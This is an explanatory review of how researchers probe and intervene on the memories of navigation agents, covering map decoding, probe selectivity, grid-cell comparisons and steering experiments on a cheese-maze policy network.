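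That increase of 0.22 overstates how much the memory helps. In one control, the second agent started with a memory full of zeros, and in another it inherited the memory of an untrained network that had been walked along the first agent's path. The second agent scored 0.13 higher with the trained memory than in either control, so the controls must have scored about 0.72, well above the first agent. This is partly because the second agent only attempted routes that the first had completed, on which the first agent's own average was 0.629/0.951, or about 0.66. The 0.13 is the better estimate of what the memory contributes, and since an untrained memory was no better than an empty one, the network must have learned to store this information.

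The inherited memory worked equally well for the return trip from goal to start, so it is more than a recording of actions to replay. In a further experiment, the second agent had no position sensor, only the inherited memory and its own previous actions, and it often completed routes of up to 5 metres.

Much of the gain came from skipping detours. Of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one excursion, a stretch of path that leads out and back. Excursions lasted 101 steps on average. The second agent skipped far more of them with a trained memory than with either control. It also crossed places the first agent had never visited, for instance by walking diagonally across a room instead of along two of its sides. On routes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the old path. That is little more than one forward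 step, so the typical shortcut was small.

### Maps and missing detours

In a third experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the agent's final hidden state into a map of the building's occupancy, 96 × 96 cells in size. They scored the map only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited. This decoder is much more powerful than a linear probe. It has two fully connected layers followed by convolutional layers that enlarge a coarse grid into a fine one.

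The score was intersection over union, the number of cells in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Over 5,000 episodes in unfamiliar buildings, the average was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. The decoded maps were rough, but the decoder often got unvisited areas right. For example, when the agent had moved along one wall, the decoder tended to predict a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor.

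The agent had never touched that second wall. The decoder had learned from its training buildings that corridors have two sides, so Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent's memory as necessary for the map but not sufficient. Such a decoder might be able to draw a plausible plan from a memory that contained only the agent's path and collisions. One could test this by giving the same decoder the path and collisions directly. If it drew equally good maps, there would be no reason to think that the agent had worked out the layout itself.

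Other decoders predicted where the agent had been. Their average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a hidden state from an unrelated episode. Positions during an excursion were harder to recover than others, although the end of an excursion, where the agent got back on course, was easier. The memory seems to retain what matters for the route to the goal and lose most of what the agent did in dead ends. A second agent cannot repeat a detour that is missing from the memory it inherits, which helps to explain the transplant results.

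Decoders could predict the agent's position about ten steps ahead. Over longer periods, they made large errors when the agent later had to turn back. This makes sense because an agent trained to be quick would not enter a dead end it had already recognised.

### No clear maps in agents with depth cameras

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map-decoding experiment with a PointNav agent that had a depth camera, but the results were inconclusive about whether an agent that can see has a better map in its memory.

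| Agent | Measure | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Intersection over union | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera | Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on the measure used for the blind agents, but lower on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells.

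The two measures can disagree because guessing affects them differently. In an area of 100 cells, 40 of them free, a decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 40/100, or 0.40, for the free region and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A decoder that finds 18 of the free cells and wrongly marks 6 blocked ones as free has a lower overlap, 18/46 or 0.39, but its balanced accuracy is 67.5%, and it clearly gives more information about the room. The untrained network's 53.1% is close to what guessing would give, so the trained memory probably does contain some information about the layout, though this is still weak evidence for a map.

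The transplant experiment was inconclusive because agents with depth cameras already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves a second agent little room to improve.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building emerges only when the task has no easier solution. A blind agent has to remember where a wall is to avoid walking into it again, while an agent with a camera can see it. They also suggest that a sighted agent might still keep a sparser record, such as which places connect to which, and rely on the camera for details. Both ideas are plausible but untested. One test would be to narrow the camera's view in stages and see whether maps become easier to decode.

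Under the conjecture, the memories of sighted agents can still have spatial content. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, decoded occupancy maps of the nearest few metres from the memory of a physical robot. But the most clearly supported finding from 2023, that navigation training alone can produce a memory from which a map can be drawn, applies to blind agents.

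### Which units hold the information

A probe that uses the whole memory does not reveal which units matter. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduces iSEE, a system for identifying those units, and applies it to first-person ObjectNav and PointNav agents. The agents' memory is a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 512 units.

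Their probes are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether unit 37 is above 0.2 and, if so, whether unit 210 is below −0.1. Boosting fits a small tree, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain, and adds up the outputs of all the trees. The result can capture combinations of units that a linear probe would miss.

To rank the units, iSEE uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a probe uses two units, A and B, to estimate the probability that the space ahead is reachable. It predicts 0.4 when it knows neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the prediction by 0.2 if A comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so A's share is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives B 0.2. Together they account for the full rise from 0.4 to 0.9. With many units, the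 share of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where n is the number of units, S runs over every set of units without i, and f(S) is the prediction when the probe knows only the units in S.

Dwivedi and colleagues could decode which nearby places the agent could reach, whether its target was visible, and how far it had come from its starting point. They also ran the trees on networks with random weights, and could still predict reachability from the PointNav network. Decoding reachability from a trained PointNav agent's memory is therefore no evidence that the agent learned to represent obstacles.

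However, SHAP values describe only the probe. If two units carry the same information, the probe's trees may rely on one and the policy on the other. So the researchers had the agents navigate again without the highest-ranked units and, for comparison, without irrelevant units.

- **Target:** the units that best predicted facts about the target were crucial, and removing them badly damaged navigation.
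- **Reachability:** removing the highest-ranked units *raised* the ObjectNav agent's success rate and hardly affected the PointNav agent.
- **Distance from the start:** the highest-ranked unit turned out to have almost the same activation all the time.

The reachability result is the most instructive. An ObjectNav agent has to avoid obstacles, and its memory contained information about them, yet it did better without the units that best expressed this information. Other units may have held the same information, or the policy may have used the current image directly. Either way, finding the information in a unit was a poor guide to what the unit did for the agent.

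Setting the nearly constant unit to zero causes a different problem. Training adjusts later layers to such a unit's usual value, so removing it can disrupt the whole calculation, even if the agent's decisions don't depend on the tiny variations that helped the probe. An ablation is therefore easier to interpret when researchers first check what the unit normally does.

Makowski and colleagues raise the same possibility for policies that follow written directions. When such a policy fails, it may have encoded the information it needed but not used it to choose an action. Disturbing the decoded information gives better evidence of whether a policy uses it. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studied a recurrent agent that sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it in small mazes. Ten combinations of its hidden units each had a correlation above 0.8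 with a matching combination of behavioural measurements. Disturbing those combinations of hidden units doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success rate.

### Probes that do the work themselves

A strong probe may compute the answer from raw ingredients in the memory. The standard check comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from a language model's activations. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which. They then defined

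selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still recommends measuring selectivity and warns that when it is low, the source of a probe's success is unclear.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this form of control. In a real sentence "love" may be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The paper argues that this can make the control too easy and unlike language, because the ideal solution is to memorise the labels of known words and guess the most common label for the rest. It agrees that probes need some kind of controlled baseline.

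Testing in new buildings partly protects navigation studies, because a memorised floor plan is useless there. But a strong decoder can still use general knowledge of buildings, as the imagined second wall of the corridor illustrates. The same concern applies to the memory transplants. The second agent trained extensively on the inherited memories, so it is in effect a very powerful probe. It may have learned to extract a shortcut from a record that the first agent could not have used that way.

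The choice of probe can greatly affect how much is decoded. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to reconstruct a grid world from the activations of a language model moving through it. In grids of 11 × 11 cells, a multilayer probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The multilayer probe was good at finding the goal and the agent but worse at finding walls.

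The paper concludes that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly. That may be right, but the toy policy's m would produce the same gap between probes, even though the toy policy never decodes the record that the stronger probe can read. Linear probes have an advantage here because the next layer of a network also begins by computing weighted sums of activations, so it could easily compute whatever a linear probe finds, though it might not.

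### When position needs extra training

The blind agents receive their exact position at every step. An agent without such a sensor has to work out where it is from its own movements, and reward may not be enough to teach it this. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025) trained PPO agents with a 512-unit recurrent memory to find food and water and avoid predators in a world of 96 × 96 cells. Each agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it, viewed from above. In the main decoding experiments, the network was also trained with an auxiliary loss to predict the agent's position relative to where it started.

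A linear probe could decode where the agent had been 50 to 100 steps earlier and where it would be up to 50 to 100 steps later. One probe per agent worked across many arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as evidence of memory and planning. But predicting an agent's future position is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because an agent that habitually follows the same kind of loop is also predictable.

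Without the auxiliary loss, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. So reward alone did not produce decodable position information in this network, and the agent did not need it in a small arena. The paper stresses that planning-like behaviour emerged without an explicit world model, but the position information had to come from direct supervision.

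First-person agents can benefit from similar help. In *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021), a plain recurrent agent that had to find several objects in turn succeeded in 16.7% of episodes when trained on reward alone and in 43.0% when auxiliary losses about spatial facts were added. With those losses, it also outperformed an agent that had a built-in map but trained without them. Some newer designs build spatial structure into the agent's memory, so it has less to learn. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (2026) organises a robot's past observations by where it made them, which improves navigation over long distances.

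An agent whose position can be decoded more accurately does not always navigate better. Mirowski and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each agent's location in the maze from its activations. In the small maze with a fixed goal, agents with higher decoding accuracy did score higher. Accuracy was 64.3% for the memoryless agent, 88.6% for the LSTM agent, and 95.4% for the depth-predicting agent.

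In an I-shaped maze, where the goal was hidden in one of four alcoves and moved between episodes, the agent whose position could be decoded more accurately scored lower. The probe decoded the best LSTM agent's position with 87.8% accuracy, and that agent scored 203 points. For the best depth-predicting agent, accuracy was 62.3% and the score was 269. The depth-predicting agent found the goal in 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.3 for the LSTM agent, and was also quicker on later visits. In this maze, an agent most needs to remember which alcove holds the goal, and a probe for the agent's own position does not measure that.

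## Comparisons with place cells and grid cells in animal brains

Long before anyone trained a navigation agent, neuroscientists looked for spatial information in animal brains by recording single cells as animals moved and comparing each cell's activity with the animal's position. Some cells were active in regular spatial patterns, and researchers have since looked for similar units in trained networks.

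Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at one or a few particular places. Grid cells, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor, also called hexagonal because each firing spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. A rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a certain way, wherever it is.

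Most researchers link grid cells to path integration (keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements). *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why shifted lattices suit this task. When the animal steps north, the next active cell in a module is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever firing spot the animal has just left, so the same rule updates the code everywhere. In mice, removing certain receptors disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and path integration got worse.

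### Measuring the tuning of a single unit

To compare a network unit with these cells, researchers first draw its rate map. They divide the floor into small squares, let the agent move around for a long time, and average the unit's activity over the time the agent spends in each square.

A grid score then measures how closely the map resembles a triangular lattice. The researcher correlates the map with shifted copies of itself, which produces a second picture, then rotates a ring of that picture and correlates it with the unrotated ring. A triangular lattice matches itself after turns of 60° and 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°, so the score is

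g = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀),

where r is the correlation at each angle. If the first two correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 and none of the others exceeds 0.1, the score is 0.5. A square lattice matches itself at 90°, so its score is negative.

For head direction, the usual measure is the length of the resultant vector,

R = |Σᵢ βᵢ (cos αᵢ, sin αᵢ)| / Σᵢ βᵢ,

where βᵢ is the unit's average activity when the agent faces direction αᵢ. R is 1 for a unit that is active in only one direction and 0 for a unit that is equally active in all. It is also 0 for a unit that responds equally to north and south and to nothing else, so a low value does not prove that a unit ignores heading.

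### Grid-like units in a DeepMind agent

The best-known comparison comes from Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. They first trained an LSTM by supervised learning, without reward. The LSTM received the speed and turning rate of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. At every step it had to reproduce the activity of 256 artificial place cells and 12 artificial head-direction cells, which the researchers computed from the rat's true position and heading. A linear layer of 512 units connected the LSTM to these outputs, and dropout randomly silenced half of these units at each training step. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position error averaged 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

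In the linear layer, 129 units had grid scores above 0.37. Only about 5% of maps with randomly rearranged firing spots score that high. The units' grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range found in rodents. Over 100 training runs, 23% of units were grid-like on average, but none were without dropout.

The researchers then built this network into an agent with a first-person camera. A second LSTM, the policy, learned from reward using A3C, an older algorithm related to PPO. It received the linear layer's current activations and a copy of the activations from the agent's last visit to the goal, called the "goal code". No gradients passed from the policy to the grid network, which kept learning from true positions. Reward therefore taught the policy to use the linear layer's output but did not create the grid-like units, which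 made up 21.4% of that layer.

The table gives average scores in two kinds of multi-room maze, with 10 points for each arrival at the goal.

| Player | Fixed layout | Doors that open and close |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with grid network | 346.5 | 284.3 |
| Agent given exact place-cell activity | 258.8 | 90.5 |
| Agent trained on reward alone | 137.0 | 48.7 |
| Human expert | 261.0 | 240.5 |

The human had only ten practice episodes in each maze. The second agent received perfect information about its position and still scored lower, so how position was encoded evidently mattered. But the linear layer also contained units tuned to walls and many with no clear tuning, so these scores can't show that the lattices were responsible.

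Two interventions give better evidence. In the first, Banino and colleagues waited until the agent had reached the goal six times, then replaced the goal code with activations recorded at another location. The agent went straight to that location and circled there, so the policy used the goal code as a destination.

The second intervention tested the grid-like units. The researchers trained an agent to tolerate some damage to the goal code, then silenced a quarter of the code's units. The agent scored 126.1 without the most grid-like quarter, 152.5 without a random quarter, and 151.7 without units that had several irregular firing spots. The grid-like units therefore seem to have mattered more than others, although the difference was only 0.38 standard deviations of the episode scores. Both control lesions excluded units strongly tuned to heading. Banino and colleagues do not mention excluding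 them from the targeted lesion, so lost heading information may explain part of the difference.

### Whether path integration leads to grids

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested whether a network develops grid cells simply by learning to keep track of its position, as the 2018 result seemed to show. The study trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, with different designs and training targets. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few developed even one unit with a high grid score.

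Whether grids emerged depended on what the networks had to output. They did not emerge when the targets were coordinates, or place cells whose activity formed a simple Gaussian bump, but they did emerge with some targets that had an inhibitory surround, which real place cells lack. Programmers create this surround by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

A short calculation explains why the surround matters. Let the narrow bump have width σ and the wide one 2σ, with the same total volume. The strength of a pattern that repeats every L metres in this target is proportional to

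F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²), with k = 2π/L.

F is zero at very long and very short wavelengths and peaks at L ≈ 6.5σ, so the target favours one spacing, about 78 cm if σ is 12 cm. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours a triangular arrangement. A simple Gaussian has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so it favours no particular spacing.

The programmer's choice of σ therefore sets the spacing of the grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that wider targets produced wider grids, and that almost every network had only one grid module, whereas brains have several. They also found that some earlier papers described the two bumps as having equal height, while the code in effect gave them equal volume. With equal heights, the wide bump dominates, and Schaeffer and colleagues' networks developed no grids.

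One of the teams whose method they criticised replied, and further replies followed. In their review, Dorrell and Whittington say the unrealistic place cells are a serious problem, but the need for careful tuning is not fatal, since the brain could use the right settings. They also report a separate doubt that the 2018 units are any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

Path integration has a more limited role in later work. Networks reliably develop grids when they must path-integrate, encode position accurately, and keep their activity low and non-negative. If they only have to encode position, the grids within a group point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns them. Schaeffer and others later obtained several aligned modules by combining further training objectives. Researchers still do not know exactly which conditions are necessary.

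A network with convincing grid cells may not use them to path-integrate. Two groups examined standard recurrent networks and found that units active along parallel bands performed the path integration, which continued to work without the grid cells. Each set of band units tracks movement in one direction, and the network combines the bands into grids because grids help it match the training target. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, grid cells are essential to updating the position estimate. Similar rate maps can therefore come from different mechanisms.

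Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like units even in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as a sign that grid codes are effective in general, but it also means that grid-like units are weaker evidence of path integration.

### Routes encoded across many units

Training on reward alone can produce units tuned to place, but not necessarily the lattice firing patterns of grid cells. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach a hidden goal at the end of a corridor. Each agent senses the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight and has a recurrent layer of 64 units. A pink wall usually blocks a shortcut into the corridor, but it is missing in a fraction p of episodes.

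Some units became active near the goal, others in the corridor or near its far entrance. The researchers measured how consistent this tuning was by calculating how much activity varied within small windows of each rate map. The maps became smoother early in training, while the agents were learning the long route, and then stopped changing. The agents kept getting better at using the shortcut for much longer. By the end of training, agents trained with p = 0.1 took an open shortcut about half the time, and those trained with p of 0.3 or more almost always did. Stable place tuning therefore accompanied basic navigation but was not enough for reliable use of the shortcut.

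Activity across the whole layer kept changing for longer. Liu and Borisyuk grouped the steps before an agent entered the corridor by whether it then took the shortcut or the long route. The distance between the two groups' 64-unit activity patterns grew throughout training, as did use of the shortcut. They conclude that the layer encodes the agent's planned path as well as its current location.

The separation also grew when the researchers used only episodes with an open shortcut, so it cannot be fully explained by the agents seeing the pink wall, which is present only when the shortcut is closed. It grew again when every agent was made to repeat the same recorded actions, so changes in behaviour cannot fully explain it either. Because these agents had not chosen their route, "planned" is a doubtful description. The activity might instead reflect small differences in position, heading or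 recent movements between the two routes. Comparing steps that match in all three could test this. Liu and Borisyuk did not remove any units to see whether the policy uses this information.

Their analysis illustrates what a search through single units can miss. Suppose s is +1 before the shortcut and −1 before the long route, and n is an unrelated quantity that ranges from −10 to 10. If one unit's activity is n + s and another's is n − s, each looks like noise to someone trying to find the route. The next layer can recover s exactly by using two weights to compute half the difference between the two activities.

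Training details can affect whether a code aligns with single units, because the next layer's weights can undo a rotation of a layer's outputs. Dropout limits such rotations because it silences units individually, which may be why the grid-like units reported in 2018 disappeared when the network was trained without it. If so, their disappearance does not mean that the spatial information was lost.

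### A code organised by goal

Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between real distances and distances in their agent's internal codes, which suggests something like a map. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the agent's 512-number codes. In a simulated bathroom, the correlation was only 0.09 over all pairs of test situations, but it rose to 0.67 for pairs with the same goal and viewing direction.

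The codes clustered by the agent's goal, and within each cluster they separated by viewing direction. They varied gradually with position only within these smaller groups. This makes sense for a policy, since an agent in one spot needs different actions for different goals and viewing directions. A multilayer decoder could still recover the agent's coordinates, so being able to decode position from a network does not imply that its code is laid out like a map.

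Muryy and colleagues also averaged the codes from two places and decoded the result. In a map-like code, this should give the midpoint. The decoder's errors did not grow steadily with the distance between the places. Errors did grow steadily with distance in a hand-built code based on the angles between visible points, as expected from a geometric representation, although that code used much simpler artificial scenes.

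### Slow features as input to a PPO agent

Instead of searching for a spatial code after training, researchers can supply one. Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, used slow feature analysis, a method that neuroscientists have used to model place and head-direction cells. It relies on the fact that pixels change quickly as an agent moves, while its position and heading change slowly. The method looks for functions yⱼ of the image that minimise

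Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩,

the average squared rate of change. Each yⱼ must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which excludes constant outputs, and must be uncorrelated with the others. By this measure, a sine wave that repeats every 100 steps is 100 times slower than one that repeats every 10.

The researchers extracted 32 such features from 80,000 images that a randomly moving agent collected in each maze layout. Many features clearly marked out rooms or corridors when coloured on a floor plan. A linear probe recovered the agent's heading to within a few degrees. The researchers then gave the features to a PPO agent without memory, which had to find a red box. The table shows the average number of steps per episode, so lower is better.

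| Input to PPO | Star maze, fixed target | Star maze, random target | Two rooms | Four coloured rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow features | 69 | 147 | 277 | 232 |
| Standard convolutional encoder | 415 | 309 | 266 | 187 |
| Principal components of the image | 773 | 1,005 | 179 | 222 |
| Random actions | 1,134 | 1,073 | 300 | 231 |

Slow features gave by far the best result when the target was always in the same arm of the star maze, a task in which an agent needs to know only its position and heading. The researchers also computed the principal components from the same images before reward training, so preparing features in advance does not by itself explain the advantage.

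Slow features did worse in the other two environments. One has two rooms that look almost identical, so the agent often cannot tell from a single image which one it is in. The other has four coloured rooms where each location looks distinct. There the agent did no better than random actions and did not react to the box even when it was in view. Lange and colleagues had removed the box from the images they used to learn the features, and they suspect that the method has limited ability to pick up such visual cues. The agent with a convolutional encoder, whose features were much harder to interpret, walked straight to the box once it saw it.

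## Changing activations to test what causes an action

A probe or a rate map can reveal spatial information that has no influence on what an agent does. Researchers test for influence by changing some activations while the agent runs. The weights and the surroundings stay the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the change.

### Ablation, resampling and steering

The toy policy with a remembered number m, a fading count of right turns, can illustrate the common kinds of edit. The policy subtracts 2m from the score for turning right. Suppose the robot has just made its first right turn and has the same depth readings as before. Then m is 1 and the score for turning right is 0.8.

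| Edit | New value of m | Score for turning right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ablation: set m to zero | 0 | 2.8 |
| Resampling: copy m from an episode with two right turns in a row | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Steering: add the difference that one right turn makes | 2 | −1.2 |

If an ablation changes what the agent does, the ablated activation plays a causal role in its behavior. But as the iSEE ablations illustrated, other units may hold the same information, and removing a unit can impair the agent just because later layers rely on the unit's usual value.

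Resampling replaces activations with ones the network produced in another scene, which makes this kind of damage less likely. It can also show which features of a scene affect the action through those activations. Suppose the action changes when the activations come from a scene with the goal elsewhere, but not when they come from a scene with the same goal position and different walls. The activations then affect the action through the goal's position, not the walls.

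A steering vector is usually the difference between a network's activations in two situations. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at every step, which tests a prediction about how behaviour will change, not just whether it will. If random vectors of the same size don't have the same effect, researchers can rule out general disruption as the cause. They still don't know whether the network's activations move in this direction without intervention.

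### Values that the network never produces

The steering edit in the table set m to 2, but without the edit m stays below 2 however many right turns the robot makes. This does no harm here. But suppose the network also had a unit that switches on only when m exceeds 3. In normal operation this unit is always off, so it receives no gradient and its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. If one of those weights happens to make a left turn more likely, setting m to 5 makes the robot turn left through a connection that it never otherwise uses. A researcher who had predicted a left turn would wrongly take this as confirmation.

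*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases pernicious. Other unnatural values are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer uses only the difference between two activations, adding 100 to both has no effect.

Resampling reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of the goal's direction. A goal straight ahead gives (1, 0), and a goal directly to the left gives (0, 1). Copying only the second activation from the left scene into the straight-ahead scene gives (1, 1), which matches no direction because the squares of an angle's cosine and sine add to 1. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single activations will eventually produce impossible combinations unless the normal activations fill a box whose sides are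 parallel to the units' axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on language models, and all three produced activations unlike the normal ones.

This leaves the results of such experiments open to doubt, though not necessarily wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

### When the maze network goes for the cheese

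The most detailed study of this kind on a navigation policy is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). They examined one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on the cheese maze. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze from above and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay still.

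This network only sometimes showed the goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues had reported, in which the agent heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

To find out what the choice depends on, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from facts about a maze whether the agent will reach the cheese. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy in mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese":

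- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three had negative weights, so the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is further away by any of these measures. The distance to the corner matters most for prediction, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it.

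The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because an ideal agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps it has to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the agent partly by being close in the picture. The evidence is fairly weak. Leaving out this distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, including this one, the straight-line distance had a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in another, while the other two distances had negative weights in all 13.

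### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels in mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from other mazes.

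| Channels replaced | Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | Decision squares where the most likely action changed | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese channels | Average change in action probabilities, all squares | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | Average change in action probabilities, all squares | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row, from 200 mazes, is good evidence that the channels influence the agent's choice mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position. They must also carry other information, because copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place still had some effect.

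The other rows, from 30 mazes, are less clear-cut. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, replacing random channels had about two thirds as much effect as replacing the cheese channels, so part of the effect comes from mixing activations from two mazes. In the last two rows, the right-hand column uses mazes with the cheese in any position. The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese channels, as expected, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference was smaller than their hypothesis suggests.

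The agent also responded to the copied activations much as it did to real cheese. It went to the spot they marked if that spot was near the top right corner, but if the spot was far from the corner, it usually went to the corner instead.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese, but in other mazes the edit did not draw it there.

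They measured this over many targets with the normalized path probability,

P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where a₀ to aₜ₋₁ are the t actions on the direct route to the target, and each factor is the policy's probability of taking that action at that point. The root makes short and long routes comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares without any cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are modest figures. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time.

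The agent was hardest to steer to targets far from the route to the top right corner, although the edit made it more likely to reach even these. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of using the cheese's position that the researchers did not find.

They also made two steering vectors for the same layer. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, while the agent is at its starting point:

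h′ = h + α (h_cheese − h_no cheese).

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes. Adding it (α = +1) had no effect. The other vector came from comparing a maze with a version where the agent could get further into the top right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

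If a vector represented how strongly the agent pursues the cheese or the corner, adding it should strengthen that pursuit and subtracting it should weaken it. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular location, and adding it may do nothing because the network has already detected the cheese.

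These experiments would be harder on a first-person agent. Convolutional layers keep the layout of their input, so when the input is a view from above, each position in a channel matches a fixed place in the maze. When the input is a camera image, each position matches a direction from the agent, so the place it matches changes whenever the agent turns. A first-person agent may also need to remember a goal that is out of sight, whereas this network's input always shows the whole maze.

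### Stable loops in a recurrent agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* studies an agent that needs a memory because it senses only the 3 × 3 cells around it. It moves through 10 × 10 grids in which about 30% of the cells are blocked. An evolutionary algorithm set its weights by trying 100,000 slightly altered copies in each generation and favouring those that ended up with the shortest paths. After reaching the goal, the agent goes back to the start but keeps its hidden state of 128 numbers, so it can improve its route on the next attempt. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes.

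An agent's actions affect what it observes next, which makes it hard to tell whether a pattern in its hidden state causes its behaviour or results from it. The study therefore treats the agent's position qₜ and hidden state hₜ as a single system:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, o(qₜ)),  aₜ = g(hₜ),  qₜ₊₁ = e(qₜ, aₜ).

Here o gives the observation at a position and e gives the position after a move. Once the agent has settled on a route, its position and hidden state repeat together on every trip, which is called a limit cycle. To see whether the cycle is stable, the researchers slightly disturbed the hidden state and estimated the Lyapunov exponent λ. After t steps, a small disturbance changes in size by a factor of about exp(λt).

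The most common value was −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random one. At these rates, a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve in the trained network and about 25 steps to double in the random one. The trained network's cycles are therefore only weakly stable.

The researchers also disconnected the network from the maze, started it from random hidden states, and repeatedly fed it the observations from a good route. The network could return to the same cycle, but they kept only the runs in which its actions matched the original route, so the test does not show how often this happens.

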